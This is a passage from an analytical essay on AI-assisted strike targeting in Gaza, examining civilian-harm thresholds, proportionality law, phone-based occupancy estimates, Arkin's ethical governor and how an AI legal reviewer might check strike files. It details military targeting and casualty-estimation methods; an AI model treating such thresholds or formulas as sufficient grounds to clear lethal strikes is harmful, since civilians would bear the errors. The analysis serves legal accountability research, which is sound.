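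If commanders weigh each strike, they should sometimes refuse one they have the authority to approve. Refusals above the threshold are weak evidence of this, because both sides agree that those strikes needed special approval. Comparing strikes with the same estimate of civilian deaths is more useful. Among strikes expected to kill ten civilians, commanders who apply the proportionality rule should refuse more of those aimed at junior operatives than of those aimed at battalion commanders. If they approve nearly everything below the threshold, whatever the target, they are probably treating the number as permission to strike.

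A low rejection rate can have an innocent explanation, however. The reservist stopped asking for strikes that would be rejected, and planners may change the weapon or the timing before a file reaches the commander. An auditor would therefore need early versions of the plans and the proposals that staff abandoned, as well as the final decisions. The hundreds of targets disqualified in 2025 can't replace these records, because the count doesn't show what share of proposals commanders refused. Three hundred refusals out of 600 proposals would indicate a strict process, but 300 out of 30,000 would be only one in a hundred.

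The time spent on each file is harder to interpret, because B.'s 20 seconds covered only the identification. The first 35 days had about 15,000 targets, or roughly 430 a day. If ten officers working twelve hours a day had approved them all, each would have had about 17 minutes per target. A hundred officers would have had nearly three hours per target. The pace of the campaign therefore does not show that nobody assessed the strikes, and giving more lower-ranking officers authority to approve them may even have left more time for each file.

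The *Times* wrote that officers "often lacked the time or resources" for certain ways of estimating casualties. The IDF replied in January 2025 that this was true of some phases of the war, when those methods were not feasible, and that it did not violate the law. The IDF may be right about the law, but going without those methods weakens the protection that a threshold offers. If staff use an area's general evacuation rate to estimate that a strike will kill 12 people, when 30 are in the building, the decision stays with an officer who should have referred it to a superior.

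Written reasons would be the best evidence of whether officers assessed each strike or only applied the threshold. "Estimate 14, within authority, approved" would suggest that they only applied the threshold. An officer who had assessed the strike would give facts about it: what the man does for Hamas, why the military cannot wait until he leaves the house, which smaller weapons the planners considered, and why the advantage justifies the expected deaths. Officers could learn to paste in standard phrases, but an auditor could find those by comparing the reasons across many files.

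The military has not published such records for the disputed strikes. In its statement, the Guardian says leaked classified documents helped it check the testimony in *NAZA*, but it does not say whether they include commanders' reasons. For now, the evidence supports the military's description of the formal system better than its claim that commanders always followed it.

### The change of August 2026

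The level of approval a strike needs can change while the law stays the same, as a recent case shows. On 4 August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Gaza strikes to require chief of staff's approval amid policy changes* relayed an Army Radio report that strikes in Gaza would now need the approval of Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff. Until then, a division commander's approval had been enough. The Jerusalem Post says the change covers all strikes, while Israel National News' *Dramatic change in Gaza strike policy* (2026) says it covers every targeted killing. When Army Radio asked for comment, the military spokesperson's unit called the policy on attacks "a decision of the political echelon".

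Officers described the effect in Ynetnews' *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*. Troops could still fire without asking if they were under threat, but deeper inside Gaza they had to seek higher approval and wait, even when they saw armed men. One officer said there had been no strike for several days. According to the article, the new level of approval effectively meant political approval in some cases.

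Proportionality did not become stricter that week, so a targeted killing that a division commander could lawfully approve in July would have been just as lawful in August, when he no longer had the authority to approve it. This supports the military's view that the rank of the officer who must approve a strike does not show whether the strike is legal. By the same reasoning, the decision to give mid-ranking officers more authority in October 2023 does not by itself show that the military had abandoned the law.

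The change also shows how much the approval level can matter. Army Radio attributed the recent fall in attacks to the tighter policy and a shortage of targets. The fall does not show that the earlier strikes were unlawful, because political leaders may have wanted fewer strikes anyway and senior officers can refuse a lawful strike for diplomatic reasons. But if requiring approval at a higher level can reduce the number of strikes, allowing it at a lower level can increase it, so a rule that only determines who decides may still affect how many civilians die.

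Referring a strike up the chain of command does not guarantee a refusal either. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays testimony from the newspaper *Haaretz* that the decision on the Jabalia strike of October 2023 went up to the chief of staff and that the strike was approved.

### What an AI reviewer would have to check

If the military's view is right, the civilian-harm threshold is not evidence of whether a strike is legal. It would then be a mistake for an AI reviewer to clear a strike because the estimate was 12 and the threshold 20, or to call one unlawful because the estimate was 25. Comparing the estimate with the threshold shows only whether the right officer is deciding, which is worth checking separately. Designers could leave the threshold out of the strike file when the AI assesses proportionality.

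The reviewer would mainly check whether someone had made a real assessment. It would look for reasons specific to the strike and check that they rest on the latest civilian-harm estimate, not an analyst's first figure. If a Lavender listing were the only basis in the file for identifying the target, the reviewer could reject the file without challenging a standing rule, because the IDF says that relying on a listing alone breaches its protocols.

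This is harder because the legal review comes before the commander's decision. A reviewer working beside the legal advisers could judge the plan for itself, but it could not check an assessment the commander had not yet made. It would have to see the file again after the commander had written down the reasons and before the aircraft attacked.

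## The view that the rules produced strikes unlawful one by one

Critics of the strikes can accept the military's full account of which officer had to approve them. They argue that if staff applied the reported rules as the insiders describe, many of the strikes were illegal no matter who approved them. If they are right, a reviewer could set the standing rules aside, test each strike against the law, and object often.

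Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, took this view soon after the Lavender investigation came out. He wrote in a post that Dawn quoted that, if the report was true, many strikes "would constitute the war crimes of launching disproportionate attacks". The computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock made a fuller case in *Automating civilian harm*, a June 2026 conference paper on Lavender. They compare its reported use with the rules of distinction, precautions and proportionality, and conclude that the military systematically violated those rules. Their evidence is journalism and insider testimony, so their conclusion, like Saul's, depends on whether the reports are accurate.

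### Doubt and the adjustable cut-off

The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not require an attacker to be certain. Michael Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), describes the standard as reasonable grounds to believe that the person is a lawful target. A score could form part of those grounds.

Rehak gave a talk on the paper in May 2026. According to a record of the evening by the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a German data-protection association (*Bericht*, 2026), he regards the adjustable cut-off as itself a mass violation of the law, because the military lowered it when targets ran short.

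If the cut-off is 80 on Monday and 70 on Tuesday, a man with a score of 75 becomes a target overnight, although the military has learned nothing new about him. The number of available aircraft has no bearing on whether he is a fighter. But an adjustable cut-off does not by itself show a breach. If a score of 70 gave reasonable grounds to believe he was a fighter, Monday's higher cut-off only set priorities, and lowering it was lawful. The military would need to know how often the system was right at the lowest score it used.

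Accuracy is hard to achieve when few people in a population are fighters. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on American tools that flag defendants as likely to commit violence, gives the condition a tool must meet. If a share π of the population has the trait, then for a share α of flags to be correct, the tool must flag people with the trait at least α(1−π)/((1−α)π) times as often as people without it.

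Schmitt estimates that Hamas's armed wing had 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began, or about one in 60 of Gaza's population of a little over two million. For 90% of the people the system marked to have been fighters, a fighter would have to be about 530 times as likely as a non-fighter to score above the cut-off. If a lower cut-off reduced that ratio to 100, only about 63% of the people marked would be fighters.

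The length of the list is another reason to doubt that 90% of the people on it were fighters. At its reported peak of 37,000 names, it was about as long as a full roll of Hamas's armed wing, so Lavender would have had to find most of the fighters in Gaza while making few mistakes. A simpler explanation is that many of the names counted as correct belonged to people with looser ties to Hamas. Rehak argues that the label could extend to administrative staff. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is a civilian unless he also belongs to the armed wing or takes a direct part in hostilities, so correctly identifying his employer would not establish that he was a lawful target.

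### Twenty seconds

According to the insiders, the remaining human check on someone marked as a junior operative took seconds and established only that the target was male. This would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake but not a male civilian, and about half of all civilians are male.

Schmitt finds criticism of the 20 seconds spent reviewing Lavender's output "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context", because that review is one step in a series. Israeli experts cited in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) also place these systems at the "very preliminary stages" of approving a target. Schmitt thinks the software can improve verification. If the military intercepts a call about a rocket attack, for example, an analyst can retrieve everything the military holds on the caller and is less likely to miss a relevant report or rely on an old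 one. He also suggests that in some circumstances a military that failed to use such systems would breach its duty to take precautions.

But Schmitt disagrees with the critics less than this suggests. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems and discusses them in the abstract. He largely follows the IDF's description of Lavender as a database with no predictive function. That description is hard to reconcile with the scoring tool that Unit 8200's head of AI described in 2023. He calls the +972 reports, taken at face value, "exceptionally troubling". He also writes that analysts can verify a rocket launcher very quickly but need far more effort to verify a person who is not currently fighting. A junior operative asleep at home belongs in the second group.

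The disagreement therefore depends on what happened after the 20 seconds. The brief first check may have done no harm if another officer went back to the intercepts to check whether the man was a fighter. But if the later staff only chose a bomb and counted the neighbours, nobody rechecked his status. Schmitt mentions that American practice sometimes requires several independent sources before analysts identify an object as a potential military objective. A reviewer could ask for the same with people, but would have to notice when two apparently separate indications came from one phone.

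The military could answer that it had too many targets to spend longer on each. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that defence where a party has deliberately shortened the time for verifying targets. The insiders say the military chose to extend home strikes from a few dozen commanders to tens of thousands of people, and the shortage of time followed largely from that choice. What is feasible depends on military needs, and officers may have had only minutes to stop a man on his way to an attack. But they could usually have spent another hour checking a target who was asleep in a house they already knew.

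### The Jabalia strike

The bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 raises the question of proportionality, and there is almost no doubt about the target. Within hours, the IDF announced that it had killed Ibrahim Biari, the commander of Hamas's central Jabalia battalion, whom it called one of the leaders of the 7 October attack. It also said the strike had collapsed tunnels beneath the buildings. Hamas denied that any commander had died and said that seven hostages had been killed. Lattimer takes the Israeli statement at face value, which rules out a mistaken identification or a stray bomb, and asks whether the strike was lawful on Israel's own account.

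Lattimer focuses largely on what planners could have known beforehand. The UN had registered more than 110,000 refugees in Jabalia's 1.4 square kilometres, and recent videos showed that many residents had ignored the Israeli warnings to leave. Earlier strikes there had reportedly killed dozens. The attack destroyed an area of at least 2,500 square metres and left at least five large craters, two of them about 12 metres wide, the size that 2,000-pound bombs make. At the camp's average density, about 200 people would live in an area that size. The actual number could have been lower because of the evacuation, or higher because apartment blocks hold more people than streets. Lattimer concludes that planners should have expected hundreds of dead and wounded. A hospital surgeon reported 400 casualties, including 120 dead.

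An Israeli spokesman said that the bombs had fallen between buildings to destroy the tunnels, and that the collapse of the buildings nearby "cannot be avoided". Lattimer replies that if the tunnels count towards the military advantage, the foreseeable collapse above them must count towards the civilian harm. Planners must likewise include people who stay after a warning in their estimate of that harm, because they are still civilians.

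Lattimer then compares the strike with American practice. In the war against Islamic State, an operation with a value of 14 or 15 required a call to Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command. The Jabalia strike killed at least 126 civilians by Airwars' count, about four times the value of 30 for Osama bin Laden. Lattimer doubts that any American or British military lawyer would have approved it. He overstates the difference when he calls it "several orders of magnitude", since even one order of magnitude would mean ten times as many.

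Exceeding another army's limits does not prove a breach, but those limits show what deaths other forces were willing to accept when fighting different enemies. Geoffrey Corn, an American scholar of military law whom JINSA quotes, says Israeli systems and processes closely resemble what American forces would use on a similar battlefield, but that he lacks the information to call all the damage justified. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), American officials told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the law, though its standards on civilian harm differed from theirs. Neither statement covers what advantage justified the deaths in Jabalia, which a reviewer would need to know before clearing the strike.

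### A junior fighter and twenty other people

Biari commanded a battalion. The reported figure of 15 to 20 civilian deaths applied to strikes on men of the lowest rank. Killing them would normally bring much less military advantage, and the military was also less certain who they were. That uncertainty affects the balance between civilian harm and military advantage.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a man is a fighter and an 80% chance that he is at home when the bomb falls. Twenty other people, all civilians, are in the house and will die whether or not he is there. If the two chances are independent and the bomb always kills the man when he is there, the strike kills on average 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 fighters and about 20 civilians. The table shows the expected results of 100 such strikes.

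| The man's status and location | Strikes | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter, at home | 72 | 72 | 1,440 |
| Fighter, elsewhere | 18 | 0 | 360 |
| Civilian, at home | 8 | 0 | 168 |
| Civilian, elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| All strikes | 100 | 72 | 2,008 |

A planner who treated both facts as certain would expect 20 civilians to die for each fighter. The table gives about 28. If only 70% of the men were fighters, the figure would be about 36. Weak identification lowers the expected advantage because the strike is less likely to kill a fighter, but the other people in the house are just as likely to die.

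The example also shows how many deaths verification could prevent. In 28 of the 100 strikes no fighter dies, and those strikes kill 568 civilians. Perfect checks would prevent all 568 deaths without sparing any fighters. Even checking only whether the man was at home would stop 20 strikes and save 400 people.

The 80% figure is invented, but a man's location was also doubtful, because the phone positions that Human Rights Watch described were approximate. A camera would not remove all doubt. As Andersin explains, facial recognition produces a probable match, and even a correct match shows only who a man is, while his status depends on other evidence.

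The law prescribes no calculation like this one. The rule of proportionality compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit. The number of fighters killed is a poor measure of advantage, since a bomb-maker and a sentry would each count as one. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, warns that relying too heavily on computational models can displace the contextual judgement that a lawful assessment needs. A commander also cannot deal with serious doubt about a man's status by discounting the advantage of killing him. If there are no reasonable grounds to believe he is a fighter, the strike is unlawful regardless of proportionality.

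The probability that a particular man is a fighter can also differ from the system's average accuracy. Imagine 1,000 marked men, half with very high scores and half just above the cut-off. If 98% of the first group and 82% of the second are fighters, the average is 90%, but that figure is wrong for every man on the list. Other evidence can change the probability again, since an intercepted order to a man's squad would raise it and a record of his work as a paramedic should lower it sharply. A reviewer would need the evidence about each man and could not simply use the 90% figure from a report on Lavender's performance.

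Even without a formula, the critics have a good case against the figure of 20. American forces typically allowed no expected civilian deaths for a low-level commander, who would outrank most people on the Lavender list. Killing one replaceable fighter usually changes little, and the requirement that an advantage be "concrete and direct" excludes one that is merely hoped for. A few junior men could be exceptions, such as one about to launch a rocket or one with a rare technical skill. A reviewer who applied the law would therefore look in the file for such a reason, and should object if the file described only a junior operative at home and 18 expected civilian deaths.

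### Waiting until he is home

Striking a man at home may also breach the separate duty to take precautions. Suppose a fighter sleeps at home among 20 relatives and walks to a guard post every morning, where a strike would probably kill two bystanders. Either strike would kill him, but if the one on the house also killed all his relatives, it would cause 18 more deaths for no additional military gain.

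Mines Action Canada writes that attacking people in their homes without confirming how many civilians are present seems to overlook this duty. An opinion piece in The National (2024) goes further, arguing that if the military singled out junior militants' homes because its surveillance worked best there, it had made killing civilians alongside the militants part of its standard procedure.

The military's best answer would be that no other place was feasible. That could well be true for some targets, since fighters may spend the day in tunnels or crowded streets, and phone data may be too rough for a strike on a moving man. But the insiders said officers bombed homes "as a first option", which suggests they did not first look for an alternative. Rough phone data also makes it less certain that the man is at home. To accept the military's answer for a particular strike, a reviewer would need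 to see which other times and places the planners considered and why they rejected them.

Rehak sees a similar problem in the choice of bombs. Officers reportedly used less precise bombs on junior targets than on senior ones, even though they could accept fewer civilian deaths when striking junior targets. The military could reply that it had a limited stock of precise bombs and might need them against Hezbollah, which is relevant to whether using them in Gaza was feasible. A shortage may excuse planners for not using a more precise bomb, but they still have to count all the civilians the less precise one would kill, and they cannot strike if that number is excessive.

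### Military advantage, the threat and Hamas's use of homes

Defenders of the strikes can answer that considering one junior fighter at a time is misleading, because an army that wants to break up Hamas's battalions has to remove thousands of ordinary members, and each death contributes to that. Lattimer acknowledges some uncertainty about how far Israel measures a target's advantage by its contribution to the whole campaign, but he insists that the law applies the test to the individual attack.

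Adding up the strikes does little to help the defence, because the civilian deaths add up too. A thousand strikes like the one in the example would kill 720 fighters, about 2% of Hamas's armed wing, and 20,000 other people. This does not estimate the actual toll, because real strikes usually killed far fewer people than the ceiling allowed. But strikes at the ceiling cannot become proportionate merely because there are many of them. The defence would have to show that the deaths of junior men had a greater effect than their number suggests, for example because a unit stopped functioning after losing a few members.

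The threat after 7 October was grave. Hamas and its allies had just killed more than 1,200 people and, by Schmitt's figures, still had tens of thousands of fighters. Such a threat can increase the military advantage of a strike on a man who is about to join an attack or ambush advancing troops, and would do so most in the first hours, when Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. But the law on when a state may go to war in self-defence has its own test of proportionality, which Lattimer distinguishes from the test for individual strikes. A threat large enough to justify a major war does not make every strike in it proportionate, so the commander still has to say how killing a particular man would reduce the threat.

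Hamas's use of homes is a partial answer to this view, and a stronger one in some cases than in others. The Cipher Brief's *Genocide Ruling and Engaging Enemies Who Use Human Shields* blames much of the civilian harm on Hamas's use of civilians as shields, including by building tunnels directly beneath civilian infrastructure. If a house has a tunnel entrance or a weapons store, destroying it brings a military advantage beyond killing the man inside, and it may be impossible to attack the tunnel without hitting the building. The argument therefore has some force for Jabalia. It is much weaker for a junior operative whose house contains only his family, because a man who goes home to sleep is not necessarily using his children as shields. Even when Hamas deliberately endangers civilians, they keep their legal protection, and the attacker must count the expected harm to them.

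## The view that a strike-by-strike reviewer would let the policy through

A reviewer can object to 18 expected deaths for one junior operative only if the strike file correctly states the expected deaths and the target's rank. Critics of the Gaza strikes also argue that the standing rules had shaped both the file and the test applied to it before any lawyer opened it. Each strike could then look lawful on paper even if the policy behind it was unlawful.

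Ben Daniel's (2026) +972 Magazine article, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, comes closest to stating this view outright. He writes that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of "thousands of discrete, legally defensible decisions". He is writing about human officers and lawyers. Whether the same would happen to an AI reviewer depends on how a rule enters the review, which can happen in at least four ways.

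### How a standing rule reaches the review

Designers could make the policy the reviewer's criterion. According to the *New York Times*, Israeli protocols divide the risk to civilians into four levels: no deaths at Level Zero, up to five at Level One, up to ten at Level Two and up to 20 at Level Three. Level Three became the standard on 7 October. An AI reviewer that checked only whether a strike stayed within the level in force would have rejected a strike on a house expected to kill 15 civilians at noon that day and cleared it after the 1 p.m. order, although neither the house nor the law had changed. On the military's account, such a reviewer would be checking whether an officer had the authority to approve the strike and reporting the result as a finding on its legality.

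The policy supplies the facts the reviewer relies on, because its identification standard decides when staff may record a man as a fighter. Some officers told the *Times* that they confirmed a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's armed wing, while other units reportedly accepted a Lavender listing alone. The label "fighter" could therefore rest on very different evidence in different files. Common Dreams relays a veteran's account in *Haaretz* that newcomers without intelligence training marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. A reviewer who accepts the label can apply the rule of distinction correctly and still approve an attack on a civilian.

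The same applies to definitions of who can be targeted. The *Times* found that permitted targets included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. Lawyers disagree about whether handling an armed group's money makes a civilian a lawful target, but once a directive has decided that it does, the strike file can state as fact that a money changer is a lawful target.

The policy might reach the reviewer as a value already assigned to the target. Proportionality requires judging the military value of the target's death. If standing guidance gives every member of the armed wing the same high value, the reviewer weighs the harm from one strike against an advantage assessed for a whole class. The *Haaretz* testimonies repeatedly describe a gap between a target's importance and the accepted civilian toll, and a veteran of a unit that coordinated air attacks said the military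 was striking Hamas drivers. This doesn't show that files contained a preassigned value, and a reviewer could question one fairly easily by asking what a particular driver did and who would replace him.

A rule or a reporting habit can keep a strike file from showing how the target was identified. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by NZ Herald, intelligence reports to leaders did not indicate whether their content came from analysts or from AI. Those reports were not strike files, and there can be good reasons for brevity, such as protecting a source. But if a strike file left out the same information, a reviewer would have no reason to ask about the score, the cut-off that day or who had last carried the phone.

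### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an early design for machine review of strikes in which rules enter as settings. His "ethical governor" for armed robots would sit between the weapon and the software that proposes firing it, and would block any shot that failed its checks.

The governor starts with a description of the target and its surroundings from sensors and intelligence. It checks the proposed shot against constraints written in logical form, taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It permits fire only if at least one constraint calls for the attack and none forbids it. Then it searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for the option that harms the fewest civilians while still being likely to destroy the target. If even that option would do more harm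 than the design accepts for a target of that military necessity, it blocks the shot.

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a test of a prototype governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor recognized a lawful target but withheld fire because a constraint protected the site.

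Before a mission, people had to give Arkin's governor the rules of engagement, the importance of the target and the civilian harm acceptable for it. Arkin meant the rules of engagement to narrow what the law allows, so a loose rule could not cancel a legal prohibition that he had coded separately. This protection works for cemeteries and hospitals, which can be marked on a map, but less well for proportionality, because "excessive" has no fixed value and someone has to choose one. If they set the limit at 20 deaths for a junior fighter, the governor would always enforce that limit. It would still look for a less destructive weapon, which some officers in Gaza reportedly did not do.

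An Israeli intelligence veteran quoted in London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* called it "the ultimate abdication of responsibility" to sit in an office and set the parameters by which an algorithm can allow civilian deaths. That seems too harsh if the people who choose the parameters are held responsible for them, but it fits a system in which the commander treats the machine's approval as the decision.

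The Gospel software reportedly enforced one rule on its users and let them adjust another. A senior intelligence officer told the sociologist Ori Schwarz, for an article in *Big Data & Society*, that the software would not accept a target without two independent sources. The same officer said that in wartime users could lower the probability score at which a candidate was worth investigating.

### Estimating who is at home from the neighbourhood's phones

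The civilian-harm estimate is the entry in the file most open to this problem, because a general method often produced it. The *Times* describes the method from interviews with 17 soldiers and officials. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and used signals at phone towers to estimate how many working phones each contained. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that people had left a given building at the same rate as the sector around it:

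estimated occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still present

Misbar's *Investigation Uncovers Decade-Long Use of Israel’s Secretive AI System in Gaza Attacks* (2025) similarly reports that analysts received a "simple formula" for estimating casualties in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza.

The formula can fail in several ways. A phone without power looks like a resident who has left. Tower signals can place a phone in the wrong neighbourhood. Three officers pointed out that people cluster together in wartime, so one house may fill up while the street around it empties. Even a correct count can become outdated. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

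On 16 November 2023 a strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was aimed at a tunnel. Sixteen relatives had lived in the house before the war, but two surviving brothers told the *Times* that 52 people were inside that day and that at least 42 died. The *Times* calculated that the formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of occupants, because most of the surrounding neighbourhood had left. It did not obtain the planners' actual estimate. Phone service had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even tracing the residents' own phones might have found nobody.

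From November, senior officers in the American Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned the Israelis that the model was dangerously imprecise. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but according to internal assessments, little or no action followed for at least several weeks.

The IDF calls the criticism of neighbourhood evacuation rates "partial and flawed". It says that the law requires a commander to use the information reasonably available when deciding, and that no army can offer a fail-safe estimate during intense fighting. It also says that its methods have had high accuracy rates and that it takes other precautions, such as visual surveillance, when feasible.

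The military states the legal standard correctly, but the warnings also count as information under it. By late November, a commander who knew of them had more reason to doubt a low civilian estimate for a house nobody had watched, and to ask for a drone to watch it.

The claim of high accuracy is harder to assess, because the IDF gave no figures. Eleven officers told the *Times* that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, which made it almost impossible to check the model. In its response to *NAZA*, reported by Fabian, the military now says that it does assess unintended civilian harm and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Comparing the estimates with the deaths in those incidents would help, although incidents that prompted a review may not be typical.

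The same response says that Israeli directives do not let staff treat an evacuation warning as permission to disregard civilians who remain. The phone model does count those civilians, but it spreads them evenly over the neighbourhood instead of estimating how many are in the house being bombed.

### One strike file and three reviewers

In a hypothetical strike, the target is a building that normally houses 40 people. Phone activity in the neighbourhood has fallen by 65%, so the estimated number of people still in the building is 40 × 0.35 = 14. But the residents are one extended family, and none of them has left.

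| Entry in the strike file | What the file contains | How staff produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Member of Hamas's armed wing | A database listing, and a soldier who heard a male voice |
| Military advantage | High | A standard value for all members |
| Civilian-harm estimate | 14 | 40 pre-war residents × 35% of phones still active |
| Civilian-harm threshold | 20 | A standing rule |

A *threshold checker* clears the strike because 14 is below the threshold of 20. It would clear a strike on this building against any target once half the neighbourhood's phones had gone quiet. It cannot detect that the family stayed, because it does not check who is still in the building.

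A *file reader* ignores the threshold and applies the law to the facts as stated. It should check whether killing one junior member justifies 14 deaths, and it may well object, which would save the family even though the number in the file was wrong. (Whether a language model would still apply the law when its instructions favour the threshold would need to be tested.) But if the target were an officer directing rocket fire, 14 deaths might be proportionate when 40 would not be. The file reader would then approve the strike because it reasoned correctly from a false number.

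A *source checker* also sees the right-hand column of the table. It cannot see the family either, but it can detect that 14 describes the neighbourhood and that nobody has counted the people in the building. If extended families leave or stay together, about 35 out of 100 such buildings hold 40 people and 65 are empty, so the average is 14 even though no building holds 14 people. The threshold checker would clear all 100 strikes, including 35 that would each endanger twice the threshold number of civilians.

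It can also test the phone figure. Suppose four in ten of the people who remain cannot charge their phones. Then 35% of phones still being active would mean that about 58% of the residents remain, and the estimate should be 23, above the threshold. The source checker could check when staff made the count, whether the network was working and whether a drone had watched the house. It would also find that the identification was weak, since a male voice adds almost nothing to a database listing.

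Answering these questions takes time. Tracing the phones of a building's pre-war residents could take more than an hour, according to the *Times*. At roughly 430 targets a day, spending an hour on each would require about 36 people working twelve-hour shifts. Hundreds of intelligence officers were searching for new targets, so the check doesn't look impossible on staff numbers alone, though few of those officers may have had the necessary skills or access. When no check is feasible, the source checker could still tell the commander that the building may hold nobody or the whole family, and ask whether the strike would be justified if everyone were at home.

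### Legal approval and the appearance of individual assessment

Ben Daniel opens with a conversation first published in the Israeli newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told ministers that his aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army had too few approved targets for that, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Five weeks into the war, the total had reached about 15,000.

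According to Ben Daniel, the government wanted more destruction than the existing procedures could produce, and AI made it possible by generating targets quickly and letting officers approve each strike in isolation. A summary of the article by TRT Haber, a Turkish news site, adds that approval by military lawyers came to legitimize the attacks when it should have restrained them. The summary also says that when the military killed people the software had marked, the military recorded them all as "terrorists", which concealed the system's mistakes.

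Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with reserve officers. Staff could use different pieces of data to link each building or person to Hamas, so every attack had its own justification even when all the targets were bombed. He argues that this could have legitimized mass killing even if the software made no errors, because easier and faster targeting multiplies the civilian deaths accepted with each approval. One senior officer told him that having a target "gives me the moral cover". +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that an army that generates targets rapidly must also authorize them rapidly.

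Some of Schwarz's interviews suggest that legal review did restrain the military. An air force interviewee said his service would refuse if a ground commander wanted a house bombed because it spoiled the view, whereas a nearby tank might simply fire. Another said he had to defend a target to a superior and was asked how he would explain it in The Hague. A reviewer who asks that question may well find out how the target was identified.

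Halevi's answer can also support either side. It shows that the need for approved targets limited the bombing at first, but an army that used better tools to find more genuine targets would have overcome the same limit. The IDF told the *Washington Post* that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced collateral damage. To decide between these accounts, an investigator would need to know what the lawyers saw and how often they refused. Ben Daniel also claims that Israel's leaders intended mass killing, which Israel denies. The argument about review doesn't depend on that claim, because a rule adopted in haste by officers who meant to obey the law could also get past a strike-by-strike reviewer.

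A legal review of the software might not catch the problem either. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass such a review, because the problem is mainly how the military uses them. A weapons reviewer could therefore approve the scoring software, and a strike reviewer could approve the individual attack, while nobody examined the rule that allowed officers to treat a score as proof.

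None of these writers makes the whole argument. Ben Daniel and Schwarz describe how human approval could legitimize a policy, the *Times* provides the evidence on estimates, Assaad and Dorsey discuss the review of tools, and Arkin's design shows where the settings go. The conclusion that an AI reviewer would clear the strikes is an inference from these points, and it depends on the military giving the AI the same finished files as its lawyers. If the AI had access to the intercepts, the tower data and the history of each entry, it could work as a source checker. It would then raise the same objection to every file built on the phone formula, and somebody with authority over the formula would have to answer it.

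## Whether the unlawfulness would be clear enough to recognize

A reviewer with honest and complete strike files could still miss an unlawful rule if the law on it were unclear. Soldiers can't take every order to a lawyer, so they have to refuse only those that are manifestly unlawful. A legal reviewer should do better, because the job includes finding violations that a soldier without legal training would overlook. The soldier's standard is still a useful minimum. If the reported rules were so plainly illegal that soldiers had to refuse to apply them, a reviewer that approved the strikes would be worthless.

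### The black flag at Kafr Qasim

The Israeli version of the standard comes from a massacre on 29 October 1956. That day the government and military decided to impose a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border. According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, a border police sergeant told the mayor of Kafr Qasim at 4:30 p.m. that the curfew would start at five. Hundreds of villagers were away at work and could not have known. The border police had instructions to shoot dead anyone outdoors after five, including women, children and people coming home. Al-Monitor (2016) reports that they killed 49 residents.

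A special military court convicted eight men and, according to Time, sentenced them to between seven and 17 years in prison. It held that an Israeli soldier must disregard a "manifestly unlawful" order. Judge Benjamin Halevi wrote that such illegality "must wave like a black flag over the given order". In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Kafr Qasim massacre*, he wrote that the standard does not cover illegality "that can be discerned only by legal scholars". *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) credits the trial with establishing the doctrine in Israeli military law.

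The curfew order was a standing rule, since it covered everyone outdoors in several villages and named nobody. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre*, the court still ruled that the soldiers had a duty to disobey it, so the doctrine isn't limited to orders for a single killing. Akevot, which publishes documents from the case, notes that the official inquiries disagreed about where the orders came from and what they contained.

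According to Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Israeli Soldiers in 1956 Kafr Qasem Massacre*, the men who fired believed they were doing the right thing, so they apparently saw no black flag. Their sincerity did not excuse them, because the test is what they should have recognized. For the same reason, a reviewer could not infer that a rule was lawful just because the unit applying it had not complained.

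The courts placed most of the responsibility on those who had applied the order. Halevi spared the eight men life imprisonment mainly because none of them had initiated the order. All eight were free by November 1959. In a separate trial, a court fined the brigade commander, Issachar Shadmi, a tenth of a lira for extending the curfew without authority.

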